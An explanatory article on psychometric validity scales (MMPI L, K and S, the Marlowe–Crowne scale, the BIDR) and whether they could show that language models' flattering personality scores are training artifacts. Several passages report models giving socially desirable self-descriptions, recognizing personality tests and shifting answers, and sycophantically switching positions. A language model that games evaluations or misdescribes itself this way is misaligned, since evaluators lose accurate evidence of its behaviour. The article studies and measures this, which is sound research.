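# Lie Scales and Impression-Management Scales as Checks on Language Model Trait Scores

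## What is a lie scale, and what would it check in a language model?

A lie scale is a set of questionnaire items that claim virtues so uncommon that marking many of them "true" suggests an idealized self-description. Psychologists include these items in clinical and personality tests to check whether the other answers can be trusted. An invented example, similar to real items, is "I have never been late." Nearly everyone has overslept or missed a bus at some point, so a test taker who marks this "true" is much more likely to be giving a flattering answer than to have a perfect record. One such answer is weak evidence, since the person may not count being a few minutes late. A dozen, on topics such as temper, gossip, litter and broken promises, are harder to explain that way, and they give the tester reason to doubt the person's answers about anxiety or drinking.

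Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, give two real examples: "I don't gossip about other people's business" and "I always obey laws, even if I am unlikely to get caught". Wetzel, Böhnke and Brown, in *Response biases*, describe scales with reversed items that name a common fault, such as "I like to gossip at times", where a denial adds to the score. Both kinds of item support the inference only if people in general approve of the good behaviour and few of them manage it.

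Lie scales are a type of validity scale, a set of items or an index computed from the answers that helps a tester judge whether a respondent's other answers are fit to interpret. The best-known examples come from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical questionnaire from the early 1940s, and the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR), a shorter research instrument. Researchers now give personality questionnaires to language models too, and the resulting profiles tend to be flattering. Could a lie scale, or something modelled on one, show that such a profile is a product of training and doesn't match the model's behaviour?

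### From answers to a T score

A self-report inventory is a questionnaire in which people describe themselves, usually by marking statements true or false or by rating their agreement on a scale such as 1 to 5. There are no correct answers. The scorer reverses the scores on items that describe the opposite of the trait, then adds or averages the numbers to get a trait score. Someone who strongly agrees with "I keep my paperwork in order", an example from Wetzel and colleagues, gets a higher score for conscientiousness than someone who merely agrees.

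Conscientiousness is one of the Big Five, the most widely used set of broad personality traits:

- Openness: curiosity, creativity and willingness to entertain new ideas.
- Conscientiousness: diligence, self-control and attention to detail.
- Extraversion: energy, boldness and sociability.
- Agreeableness: kindness and readiness to cooperate.
- Neuroticism: proneness to anxiety, anger and low mood, with calm at the low end.

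A raw score of 40 means nothing until the tester knows what other people score. Test developers therefore give the inventory to a large reference group, and the distribution of that group's scores supplies the norms. Most clinical tests then convert raw scores into T scores, which have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in the reference group:

T = 50 + 10 × (x − M) / SD

Here x is the raw score, and M and SD are the mean and standard deviation of the reference group. If that group averages 30 with a standard deviation of 5, a raw score of 40 lies two standard deviations above the mean and becomes a T score of 70. (Many MMPI scales use an adjusted conversion, so that a given T score marks the same percentile on each of them.)

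A T score thus compares someone with a particular group of people. The first MMPI norms came mostly from visitors to the University of Minnesota Hospital, many of them rural Minnesotans with about eight years of schooling. When the developers of the second edition collected new norms decades later, the new sample had higher raw scores on the clinical scales, so the same raw score now gave a lower T score. *Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-3 (MMPI-3) Technical Manual* (Ben-Porath and Tellegen, 2020) attributes the higher scores partly to new instructions that pressed people to answer every item, real psychological change and a greater willingness to admit unattractive things. The norms for the current edition, the MMPI-3, come from 1,620 American adults. A language model's T score would compare its answers with theirs, which is meaningful only if the answers mean the same thing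 in both cases.

People who use trait scores assume, as Wetzel and colleagues put it, that only the trait and random error influence the answers. In its simplest form, this is x = t + e, where x is the score, t is the trait and e is the error. A response bias, a systematic tendency to answer on some basis other than what the item is about, adds another term, giving x = t + b + e. Random errors tend to cancel over many items, but a bias does not, so nobody can tell a large t from a large b using the total alone. Validity scales are meant to provide separate evidence about b.

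### What validity scales look for

Ben-Porath and Tellegen write that a test taker has to read, understand and accurately answer the items, and that the tester has to consider whether this happened before drawing any conclusion about the person. Pearson, which distributes the MMPI-3, lists ten validity scales among the test's 52. Three check for answers that do not respond to the content of the items, five for over-reporting and two for under-reporting.

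A respondent may skip items, answer at random or stick to one option, regardless of what the items say. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree, or to answer "true", whatever the item says. To detect such answering, the MMPI's developers searched the whole item pool for pairs with strongly correlated answers and closely related content. In an invented example, a respondent contradicts himself by marking "true" for both "I sleep well most nights" and "I often lie awake for hours". If he does so on many pairs of opposites, he is probably agreeing with everything; if his contradictions follow no pattern, he is probably not reading. Testers need to rule this out before they look at a lie scale, because every "false" answer raised the score on the older MMPI lie scale, so someone who marked "false" throughout would have appeared to claim extreme virtue.

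Over-reporting is the exaggeration of faults and symptoms, for instance by a claimant in an injury suit. Tests detect it mainly with items that few people endorse. For one scale of the MMPI-2-RF, the edition before the current one, the developers picked items endorsed by no more than 10 per cent of the men and no more than 10 per cent of the women in the reference group. A person who endorses a great many of them is either very ill or exaggerating. Because some people really are very ill, the test has another scale made up of items that even psychiatric patients rarely endorse. Whether an answer is suspicious therefore depends on the comparison group, and this is a bigger problem with language models.

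Lie scales are designed to detect under-reporting, which is denying or minimizing faults and symptoms. The MMPI has two scales for this, L and K. L is now titled "Uncommon Virtues", and K measures claims of good psychological adjustment.

A flattering profile may reflect socially desirable responding, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, whether or not they are true. Unlike acquiescence, this bias requires the respondent to understand the item. An acquiescent person agrees with both "I am often anxious" and "I stay calm under pressure", whereas a person with a strong desirability bias rejects the first and agrees with the second. Psychologists usually divide the bias into impression management, which is aimed at an audience and usually taken to be deliberate, and self-deceptive enhancement, an overly favourable self-description that the respondent believes. They have long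 disputed whether a high score on a desirability scale reflects style, meaning either of these biases, or substance, meaning that the person has desirable traits.

### Four sources of a favourable score

Pre-training on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant, partly by rewarding the answers that human raters or other models prefer. The preferred answers tend to be helpful, even-tempered and careful, which is roughly how an agreeable, calm and conscientious person writes. Trait scores partly reflect this. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to six base models and their post-trained versions. The post-trained versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, but did not differ significantly on conscientiousness.

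A developer may also target trait scores directly, even without training the model on the questionnaire. Suppose a company has ten candidate versions of a model and releases the one with the best agreeableness score. In the notation above, the company has selected for t + b + e, so some of that version's advantage may come from b.

A high score for a desirable trait, or a low one for neuroticism, can therefore come about in different ways. One is a changed disposition. Post-training may have made the model more agreeable in its ordinary work, for example by making it more patient with rude users and more likely to concede a point gracefully, and the questionnaire scores would reflect that. "Disposition" here means only a behavioural tendency, which is how often a system produces a certain kind of output over some range of situations. Glass has a disposition to shatter, so the word doesn't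 imply feelings, a self-image or an inner life.

The score may instead reflect a general tendency to pick the more desirable answer on almost any item about itself, whatever the model does elsewhere. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) found large effects of this kind in nine models that rated items one at a time. Another sign is a gap between answers to direct and indirect questions. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites work by Ye and colleagues in which models avoided less desirable values such as hedonism when describing themselves, but revealed them when answering indirect prompts set in a context. A changed disposition should have shown up in both kinds of answer.

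Training on the test's own items, or on close copies, would be a narrower route. Well-known inventories are widely available online, along with their scoring keys. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models for traces of four inventories. When an item's key word was blanked out, the models restored it 39 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79 per cent of the time. The models matched items to the traits they measure almost perfectly, and the stronger models could choose answers that produced a requested score.

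This is weaker evidence of training on the items than it sounds. A model can match "is reserved" to extraversion by using some knowledge of psychology, without remembering the test. When the models had to reproduce an item from the inventory's name and the item's number, their versions were on average no closer to the original than a plain definition of the trait (a similarity of 0.31 against 0.32), though GPT-5 reached 0.56. Seeing the questions also doesn't by itself teach a model flattering answers to them. Someone would have to train it on the items together with the desirable responses, or on material similar enough to have the same effect, and Han, Song and colleagues do not show that any developer did.

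A model can also recognize that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could tell, with more than 90 per cent accuracy, that five randomly chosen Big Five questions came from a personality survey. Human test takers always know they are being tested, too. Recognition inflates a model's score only when it changes the model's answers, as happened when the prompt told these models that they were completing a Big Five survey.

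An optimization artifact is a trait score that training has raised (or lowered, for neuroticism, where low scores are favourable) without a matching change in the behaviour that testers use the score to predict. If the score changed because the behaviour did, it is not an artifact. A general lean toward favourable answers, training on the test items, and test recognition all count when training has made the answers more favourable without changing the behaviour to match. Neither the developer nor the model has to intend this, if a model can intend anything. Some score changes are likely to be only part artifact. If agreeableness rises by ten T points and the change in behaviour would justify four, the other six are artifact.

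The definition depends heavily on behavioural evidence, which is still thin. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues also gave twelve post-trained models a set of tasks that included risk-taking, social bias and sycophancy. For sycophancy, a model first answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a contrary opinion from the user, and the researchers recorded whether it switched. Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. This makes an artifact plausible but does not demonstrate one, because the researchers analysed each model separately, across repeated runs with different prompts and settings. They tested whether a run with more agreeable self-ratings also showed more agreeable conduct, but did not test whether post-training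 had changed a model's scores and its conduct by different amounts.

Of the possible sources of an artifact, a lie scale most directly checks for a general tendency to choose flattering answers. A model with that tendency should also agree with "I have never been late". The scale might miss the effect of training on a Big Five questionnaire alone, which may not change answers to the lie items. It might also miss a model that recognizes the test, since that model may have read what lie scales are for. The answers are also hard to interpret. A chatbot keeps no appointments, so "I have never been late" could be literally true of it, an answer in the voice of an imagined person, or neither. Testers suspect a person who claims perfect punctuality because they know roughly how rare it is, but they have no such rate for language models.

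## How do the L and K scales of the MMPI work?

Starke Hathaway, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota Hospitals, and J. C. McKinley, who headed psychiatry and neurology at the university, designed the MMPI to help diagnose patients. According to *Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-3 (MMPI-3) Manual for Administration, Scoring, and Interpretation* (Ben-Porath and Tellegen, 2020), they gave a large pool of statements to groups of patients with known diagnoses and to people who were not patients. For each diagnosis, they kept the items that the patients and the non-patients answered differently, a method called empirical keying. An item could therefore join the depression scale even if it did not seem to be about depression.

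The purpose of many items was obvious, though. A patient who wanted to go home could guess which answer to a question about hearing voices would help him, and empirical keying offered no defence if he gave it. Hathaway and McKinley therefore included validity scales from the start: a count of unanswered items, a scale of rarely given answers called F (for "Infrequency"), and L (for "Lie"). K followed soon after publication.

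### L: fifteen small faults

Hathaway and McKinley chose the L items by judgement rather than empirical keying. They took the idea for the items from Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who studied cheating and lying among American schoolchildren in the 1920s. Hartshorne and May asked the children about good conduct that few manage all the time.

The L scale has 15 items. Each names a minor fault or unflattering impulse that most people admit to, and the respondent gets a point for each answer of "false". Macmillan's *A Sample of MMPI-2 Scales* lists one item in shortened form as "Sometimes want to swear".

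It is easy to guess what the L items are for. University of Minnesota Press' *Interpretation of MMPI-2 Validity Scales* (2015), a set of training slides for clinicians, calls them "obvious" and says they are meant to detect intentional under-reporting. Their obviousness limits which under-reporters the scale can catch. A job applicant with some sense of how he comes across will realize that people won't believe he never loses his temper. He can admit to swearing, deny his drinking, and still get an ordinary L score.

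### K: patients with normal profiles

Paul Meehl, a student of Hathaway's, worked on this less obvious kind of defensiveness. According to *A Great Pioneer of Clinical Science Remembered* (2005), he developed the K scale for his doctoral dissertation, and in his first article, published in 1945, he argued for a strictly empirical approach to building tests. He and Hathaway described the scale in a 1946 paper, *The K Factor as a Suppressor Variable in the MMPI*.

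Meehl and Hathaway began with 50 psychiatric patients, 25 men and 25 women, whose MMPI profiles looked normal even though the hospital had diagnosed a disorder. They compared the patients' answers with those of the Minnesota reference group, item by item, and kept the 22 items on which the rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. Since the patients' clinical scores looked normal, the remaining differences probably reflected how they described themselves.

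Gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 patients, the standard error of a percentage near 50 is about 7 points, so a 30-point gap is more than four standard errors. A bigger worry is that all 50 patients came from one hospital and may have been guarded in ways that patients elsewhere were not.

Severely depressed patients and some patients with schizophrenia scored very low on the 22 items because they described themselves harshly, so a low score could indicate either frankness or illness. Meehl and Hathaway added eight items to bring these patients' scores back towards the normal range, for a total of 30.

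One K item, again in Macmillan's shortened form, is "Often feel useless", and answering "false" scores a point. This denial is more believable than denying that one ever wants to swear, because plenty of people seldom feel useless, and no single answer of this kind would make a clinician suspicious. University of Minnesota Press describes the K items as "subtle" and the under-reporting they are meant to detect as unintentional. On that description, K is closer to self-deceptive enhancement and L to impression management, although neither score can show what a respondent privately believes.

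Meehl and Hathaway needed each patient's diagnosis to find the K items, because they could not tell from questionnaire answers alone that a normal-looking profile was wrong. Repeating the procedure with language models would require similar outside evidence, such as a record of rude or careless behaviour by models whose questionnaire profiles look agreeable and conscientious.

### Why answering "true" throughout gives low scores

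All 15 L items and 29 of the 30 K items add a point when answered "false". A respondent who answers "true" to every item therefore scores 0 on L and 1 on K, while one who answers "false" to every item scores 15 on L and 29 on K.

The effect is nearly as strong in milder cases. Someone who answers "true" to nine items in ten, regardless of content, has an expected L score of 15 × 0.1 = 1.5. Their expected K score is 29 × 0.1 from the items that score for "false", plus 0.9 from the one that scores for "true", or 3.8 out of 30. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer will average 7.5 on L and 15 on K.

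The first of these people never considered what the items meant, so the two low scores show nothing about frankness, though a clinician who saw only the scores might think the person unusually frank. A language model with a strong tendency to agree would produce the same pattern. Its acquiescence could hide a tendency to give flattering answers, because the two biases push the L score in opposite directions.

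### The K correction

A high K score gives a clinician a reason to distrust a profile that shows few problems. Meehl and Hathaway also wanted to correct the profile. In *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, Crowne and Marlowe (1960) cite Meehl and Hathaway's work as an attempt to correct statistically for "faking good" or "faking bad", and contrast it with work that only studied response habits or rated how desirable each item sounded.

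The repair consists of adding a fraction of a person's K score to the raw score on some of the clinical scales. The idea is that a guarded patient has left out some symptoms, and that K indicates roughly how many. McKinley, Hathaway and Meehl set the fractions in a 1948 paper. For each scale they tried different amounts of K and kept the amount that best separated patients with the diagnosis from people without it. Five scales received a correction and five did not:

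| Clinical scale | Fraction of K added |
|---|---|
| 1. Hypochondriasis | 0.5 |
| 2. Depression | none |
| 3. Hysteria | none |
| 4. Psychopathic deviate (rule-breaking, conflict with authority) | 0.4 |
| 5. Masculinity–femininity | none |
| 6. Paranoia | none |
| 7. Psychasthenia (anxiety and obsessive worry) | 1.0 |
| 8. Schizophrenia | 1.0 |
| 9. Hypomania | 0.2 |
| 0. Social introversion | none |

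The scorer adds half of the K score to the raw hypochondriasis score and all of it to the raw psychasthenia score. A man with a K score of 20 and raw scores of 8 and 10 on these scales therefore gets corrected scores of 18 and 30. The scorer then converts these to T scores, using norms from a reference group whose scores were corrected the same way. As a result, K changes a T score much only when it is well above or below average.

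On the psychasthenia scale, this man reaches 30 with 10 points from his answers about anxiety and worry and 20 points from K. A woman with a raw score of 22 and a K of 8 also reaches 30, although she has reported more than twice as many problems. Pearson brought uncorrected T scores back into its extended MMPI-2 report partly so that interpreters can see how much the answers and the correction each contribute. Pearson recommends looking at them particularly when the K score is far from average, with a T score below 40 or above 65.

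### Suppressor variables

The correction relies on statistical suppression. A suppressor variable improves a prediction by accounting for unwanted variation in another predictor, even though it does not predict the outcome itself. If another measure s depends only on b, the bias in x = t + b + e, a tester can use s to remove b from x and get closer to the trait, t.

To see how much this helps, let y be the criterion the tester wants to predict, such as a psychiatrist's rating of how disturbed a patient is. Suppose the test score x, the suppressor s and the criterion y are each standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that s and y are uncorrelated. Let r_xy be the correlation between x and y, and r_xs the correlation between x and s.

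1. Subtract from x the part that s predicts, which leaves x − r_xs × s.
2. The variance of this remainder is 1 − r_xs², which is smaller than the original variance of 1.
3. Its covariance with y is still r_xy, because the subtracted part had no relation to y.
4. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the remainder gives the new correlation with the criterion:

R = r_xy / √(1 − r_xs²)

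Suppose the test score correlates .40 with the criterion and .50 with the suppressor. Then R = .40 / √.75 = .46, and the share of variation in the criterion that the tester can predict rises from 16 to 21 per cent. That is a modest gain from a fairly strong suppressor. A weak one, with r_xs = .20, raises R only from .40 to .41.

On the MMPI, symptom scales correlate negatively with K because guarded people report fewer symptoms. The correction therefore subtracts a negative multiple of K, which adds points to the score. The gain does not depend on the sign of r_xs, because the formula squares it.

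The improvement depends on the assumption that s and y are uncorrelated, which is doubtful for K. A well-adjusted person can truthfully deny feeling useless, and that denial raises their K score. Suppose K correlates −.20 with disturbance, because healthier people score a little higher on it, and −.50 with the symptom scale. Step 3 now gives a covariance of .40 − (−.50 × −.20) = .30, and dividing by √.75 gives .35. The same correction that raised the correlation from .40 to .46 in the first example lowers it to .35 here. With these numbers, the best amount of K to add is exactly zero.

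K can measure defensiveness well and still fail as a correction if it also partly measures psychological health. Pearson states that research has found the K correction does not improve validity and in some cases reduces it. Correcting a language model's agreeableness score with a lie scale would have the same problem. If post-training had made the model both more agreeable in its work and more inclined to claim virtues, the correction would remove some of the real change along with the bias.

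### The companion scales

The original test was poor at detecting people who answer without regard to content. The MMPI-2, published in 1989, added two scales for this, VRIN and TRIN, built from the pairs of related items described earlier.

TRIN (True Response Inconsistency) detects people who mark "true" throughout. It uses 20 pairs of items with opposite content. The scorer counts the pairs answered "true" twice, subtracts the pairs answered "false" twice, and adds a constant. The T score never falls below 50, and a letter after it gives the direction, so 85T means too many "true" answers and 85F too many "false" ones. University of Minnesota Press treats a score above 80 in either direction as a sign of fixed responding and lists interpreting L, K and S among TRIN's uses. A TRIN score of 85T is enough to explain a very low L score.

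VRIN (Variable Response Inconsistency) is meant to detect random answering. Its item pairs may be similar or opposite in content, and the scorer counts contradictions whatever their direction. University of Minnesota Press considers the whole profile uninterpretable when VRIN is above 80. It also says that scores below 40 may indicate "hypervigilance", meaning that the respondent took unusual care to be consistent.

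F originally had 64 items by Pearson's count, each scored for an answer that few people in the Minnesota reference group gave. A shortened example is "Something wrong with mind", where "true" is the rare answer. Clinicians use F mainly to look for over-reporting, but random answering raises it too. Someone answering at random would give the rare answer to about half the items, far more than almost any attentive respondent, so the clinician checks VRIN before drawing conclusions from F. The MMPI-2 developers removed four F items with objectionable content and kept the other 60. Ben-Porath and Tellegen note that several of these no longer worked, even with the same wording, because the answers had stopped being rare in the new reference group.

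James Butcher and Kyunghee Han introduced a third under-reporting scale, S (Superlative Self-Presentation), in 1995 because they wanted one better suited than K to people outside psychiatric settings. They compared job applicants with the reference group, whose members had answered anonymously, and selected items that the applicants endorsed more often. Meehl and Hathaway had used diagnoses instead. Applicants have an obvious reason to look good, but they may also be healthier on average than the general population, in which case some of the selected items would measure real differences between the groups.

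S has 50 items, 44 of which are scored when answered "false", so indiscriminate answering distorts it much as it distorts L and K. Pearson's *MMPI-2 Scales* (2019) lists its five subscales as beliefs in human goodness, serenity, contentment with life, patience or denial of irritability, and denial of moral flaws. Developers might train a chatbot to express the first four as a matter of tone. A high S score from such a model would be hard to interpret, since its reported patience could accurately describe how it writes to users.

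### What later editions kept

The committee behind the MMPI-2 wanted clinicians to be able to keep using decades of research on the old scales, so it left L and K unchanged and retained the K correction.

The scales changed more in 2008 with the MMPI-2-RF, a shorter version with newly built scales. Ben-Porath and Tellegen pooled the items of L, K, S and two older measures of favourable self-presentation, then ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Their samples included job applicants, clinical patients and people whom researchers had told to under-report. Two groups of items kept appearing, one about moral virtue and the other about good psychological adjustment. The developers built a 14-item scale from each group, with no item on both.

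The new L scale has 14 items, 11 of which come from the old one. Three of the 14 score for "true", which reduces the problem with one-sided answering. Someone who marks every item "true" now scores 3 instead of 0, and someone who marks every item "false" scores 11 instead of the maximum of 14. All 14 items of the new K scale come from the old K, and five of them had also been on S, which no longer exists as a separate scale.

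The MMPI-2-RF and its successor, the MMPI-3 of 2020, also dropped the K correction. Scorers no longer add any part of K to another scale, so clinicians read K only as a separate score, as they have always read L.

On the MMPI-2, L stood for "Lie" and K for "Correction". The MMPI-2-RF and MMPI-3 keep the letters but call the scales "Uncommon Virtues" and "Adjustment Validity". Ben-Porath and Tellegen define L in the MMPI-3 as "Rarely claimed moral attributes or activities" and K as claims of an uncommonly high level of adjustment. Both definitions describe what the respondent has claimed without implying that it is true or false.

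### How clinicians read a high score

A high score on either scale has more than one possible explanation. For L, University of Minnesota Press lists intentional under-reporting, lack of insight, a very traditional outlook and indiscriminate "false" answers. The clinician can test for indiscriminate "false" answers with TRIN. A traditional outlook is harder to test for, because a person from a strict religious community may in fact avoid some of the things that most people admit to. For K, the publisher lists only defensiveness and psychological well-being, which imply opposite conclusions about the patient.

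Clinicians use a high L score to decide what they can conclude from the rest of the profile, not as proof of lying. If L is high and the symptom scales are low, they cannot conclude that the patient is free of symptoms, because a healthy person and a sick person who denied everything would both produce that profile. But a patient who denies ever wanting to swear and still reports severe anxiety has probably not exaggerated the anxiety, and may have played it down.

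On this reading, a high L score from a language model would make its low neuroticism score uninformative. The high L score would not show that the model behaves anxiously or erratically, and finding that out would still require observing its behaviour.

University of Minnesota Press gives a similar warning for K, but only for clinical settings. When psychiatric patients claim to be extremely well adjusted, the claim conflicts with the reason they are being assessed. The same score from healthy job applicants may be accurate.

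## How does the BIDR separate impression management from self-deception?

Crowne and Marlowe found the same ambiguity in healthy students' scores. Researchers in the 1950s often measured socially desirable responding with a 39-item scale by the psychologist Allen Edwards. He took statements from F, L, K and an anxiety scale and kept those that ten judges unanimously classed as desirable or undesirable. Many of the items described symptoms, so a student who denied sleeping badly or worrying about misfortunes scored high on desirability whether she was hiding her symptoms or had none. Because few students have such symptoms, many of the high scores probably came from truthful answers.

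### The Marlowe–Crowne scale

To remove this confound, Crowne and Marlowe looked for items like those on the L scale but left out anything that suggested mental illness. They started with 50 items and kept the 47 on which at least nine of ten judges agreed about the desirable answer. They then gave these to 76 students and kept the 33 that best separated high scorers from low scorers. For example, one item is about always being courteous, even to disagreeable people, and another is about never having intensely disliked anyone.

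Eighteen items score a point for "true" and 15 for "false", so someone who gives the same answer throughout gets either 18 or 15 points. Both totals are within one standard deviation of the 13.7 average of the 120 students Crowne and Marlowe tested, so indiscriminate answering distorts this scale much less than it distorts L.

Another ten judges rated how maladjusted a person would seem after giving the undesirable answers, from 1 (extremely well adjusted) to 5 (extremely maladjusted). Edwards's items averaged 3.9 and the new ones 2.8, close to neutral. Crowne and Marlowe also gave both scales and the MMPI to 37 students. These are some of the correlations:

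| MMPI scale | Edwards scale | Marlowe–Crowne scale |
|---|---|---|
| Psychasthenia | −.80 | −.30 |
| Schizophrenia | −.77 | −.40 |
| Depression | −.72 | −.27 |
| K | .65 | .40 |
| L | .22 | .54 |

A correlation of −.80 is about as strong as the reliability of the two scales allows, which suggests that Edwards's scale and the psychasthenia scale measured nearly the same thing. The new scale correlated more strongly with L and less strongly with the symptom scales than Edwards's scale did. With 37 students, the individual correlations are imprecise, but the difference on psychasthenia is too large to attribute to chance.

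Crowne and Marlowe took the remaining correlations as a better estimate of how much desirability affects MMPI answers. These correlations can't establish that, because students with fewer symptoms may also be more courteous.

Crowne and Marlowe attributed high scores to a need for approval. Crowne (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls that high scorers in their later experiments were more conforming, cautious and easily persuaded than people who described themselves more frankly. On this account, people give desirable answers because they want approval and expect such answers to earn it. This leaves open whether they believe the answers.

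### Paulhus's two factors

Desirability scales often did not correlate strongly with one another, as they should have if they all measured the same bias. For example, Edwards's scale and the Marlowe–Crowne scale correlated only .35.

In *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984), the psychologist Paulhus ran a factor analysis of the common social desirability scales, including the MMPI's L scale and the Marlowe–Crowne scale. He interpreted the two main factors as self-deception and impression management. Edwards's scale correlates mainly with self-deception, the Eysenck lie scale mainly with impression management, and the Marlowe–Crowne scale substantially with both.

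Harold Sackeim and Ruben Gur wrote separate questionnaires for deceiving oneself and deceiving others in 1978. *Comparing Continuous and Dichotomous Scoring of The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding* (Stöber, Dette and Musch, 2002) points out that respondents raised their scores on the first by denying bad qualities and on the second by claiming good ones. The two questionnaires might therefore have differed only because some people prefer to deny faults and others prefer to claim virtues. Paulhus tested both explanations against students' answers, and the division into self-deception and impression management fitted better.

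*Two-component models of socially desirable responding* also compares scores under anonymous and public conditions, and reports that the scales most closely tied to the impression management factor rose most when people answered publicly. This is stronger evidence than the factor analysis, which can show that two groups of answers vary separately but not why. A change of audience should affect answers meant for an audience more than answers that people sincerely believe.

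Paulhus recommended that researchers control for impression management in personality scores, but not for self-deception. One reason, based on later findings, is that people with high self-deception scores tend to report more self-esteem and less anxiety, so correcting for self-deception carries the same risk as the K correction.

### Forty items in two halves

The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR) grew out of this work. Paulhus rewrote some of Sackeim and Gur's items, added new ones and arranged them so that each half of the inventory mixes claims of good qualities with admissions of bad ones. He began distributing Version 6 in 1988 and published it in a 1991 chapter, and it is still the usual research version. It has 20 items for self-deceptive enhancement and 20 for impression management, and half of each set is reverse-scored.

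The self-deceptive enhancement items include one about always knowing why one likes things and a reverse-scored one about finding it hard to break a bad habit. These items concern insight, self-control and certainty, and a person could sincerely overrate himself on all three. The impression management items include one about not listening in on private conversations and a reverse-scored one about occasional speeding. People usually know whether they have done these things, so Paulhus reasoned that a false answer was more likely to be deliberate.

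*The Self-Report Method* quotes another item, the statement that one's first impressions of people are always right. Agreeing with it does not count as evidence of being a good judge of character.

In practice, people who score high on one half of the BIDR are a little more likely to score high on the other. Stöber and colleagues found correlations of .35, .20 and .12 between the halves in three German samples.

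### One set of answers, two scores

Respondents usually rate each BIDR item from 1 ("not true") to 7 ("very true"). The scorer reverses the negatively worded items by subtracting their ratings from 8, then either adds up all the ratings (continuous scoring) or counts how many are 6 or 7 (dichotomous scoring).

Here is an invented set of answers to five paraphrased impression management items:

| Item | Rating | After reversal | Dichotomous point |
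|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the law even when unlikely to be caught | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Sometimes drives too fast (reversed) | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Has taken sick leave without being ill (reversed) | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Avoids listening to private conversations | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Doesn't gossip | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **25** | **3** |

This respondent claims to keep every rule but admits to being nosy. If a second person gives mildly favourable answers throughout, so that every rating is 5 after reversal, his continuous score is also 25, but his dichotomous score is 0.

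Paulhus recommended dichotomous scoring so that only people who exaggerate would get high scores, since mild agreement with a flattering statement may well be accurate. Stöber and colleagues object that some people just prefer the ends of a rating scale. Someone who rates all 20 items in one half at 7 without reading them gets ten 7s and ten 1s after reversal. The continuous total is 80, the midpoint of the possible range, because the balanced wording makes the high and low ratings cancel out. The dichotomous score is 10, about twice the average in a sample of 101 German students. A tester who used only dichotomous scoring could mistake this person for someone with a flattering self-image.

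Most direct comparisons have favoured continuous scoring. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the answers to a scale's items agree. In that student sample, alpha for self-deceptive enhancement was .69 with continuous scoring and .59 with dichotomous scoring, and for impression management it was .73 and .68. The continuous scores also correlated more strongly with another desirability scale, at least for self-deceptive enhancement.

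A second study had 55 people, most of them secondary-school students, answer the BIDR normally and then again with instructions to make either a good or a bad impression. Among those trying to look good, scores on both halves rose sharply under both continuous and dichotomous scoring. Impression management rose by about 2.1 standard deviations with continuous scoring and 2.4 with dichotomous scoring, so continuous scoring was no better at detecting the kind of distortion that lie scales are meant to catch.

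Continuous scoring had an advantage among participants trying to look bad. Their continuous impression management scores fell by 21 points, as expected, while their dichotomous scores barely moved. Their dichotomous scores for self-deceptive enhancement went up. Stöber and colleagues suggest that these participants expected boundless self-confidence to make a bad impression.

In *Comparing Continuous and Dichotomous Scoring of Social Desirability Scales*, Schnapp, Eggert and Suhr (2017) gave a six-item German version of the BIDR to family doctors twice and analysed the responses of 166. Impression management scores were more stable with continuous scoring than with dichotomous scoring, but the scoring method made no real difference for self-deceptive enhancement. Schnapp and colleagues also warn against relying on alpha, which a test developer can raise just by asking a narrower set of questions.

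Noteborn, Hildebrand and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Examining a Dutch short form of The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding*. In samples of 577 and 719 adults, they found that dichotomous scores generally fitted their statistical models better and were more internally consistent. The translation, the sample or the method of analysis may explain the difference. Stöber and colleagues write that most researchers score the BIDR continuously, while Noteborn and colleagues write that most score it dichotomously, so a published score is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

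### Superheroes and saints

The two halves of the BIDR differ in content as well as in whether the respondent is supposed to believe the answers. The self-deceptive enhancement items are mostly about being rational, confident and in control, while the impression management items are mostly about obeying rules and treating people decently. If a person scores high on only one half, the reason could be the kind of deception it is meant to measure or the kind of virtue its items describe.

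Psychologists call the first kind of content agentic, meaning it concerns competence, strength and getting things done. Communal content concerns niceness, cooperation and keeping to the rules. Paulhus argues that desirability divides along these lines. A factor analysis of people's ratings of how desirable various traits are can produce as many as ten dimensions, but the agentic and communal ones dominate when the analyst allows only two.

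In 2002 Paulhus crossed this distinction with the older one. Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding* describes the result as four measures of self-presentation, and Lanz and colleagues give their names:

| | Agentic content | Communal content |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-deception** | Self-deceptive enhancement: sincerely overrating one's abilities or status | Self-deceptive denial: sincerely denying bad impulses |
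| **Impression management** | Agency management: deliberately promoting one's competence, fearlessness or strength | Communion management: deliberately minimizing one's faults |

The original BIDR covers only part of this table. Its self-deceptive enhancement half belongs in the top left, and its impression management half was meant for the bottom right. *The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding*, Paulhus's page about the test, offers additional items for self-deceptive denial, which bring the total to 60.

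The impression management half of the BIDR may also measure self-deception. Schnapp and colleagues describe a revised interpretation, from Paulhus's 1998 work with Oliver John, in which both halves do. High scorers on one half ascribe "superhero-like" qualities to themselves, and high scorers on the other "saint-like" ones. Someone who claims never to gossip may be trying to impress the tester, but may also have forgotten the gossip or not count it as gossip, and the wording of the item can't show which.

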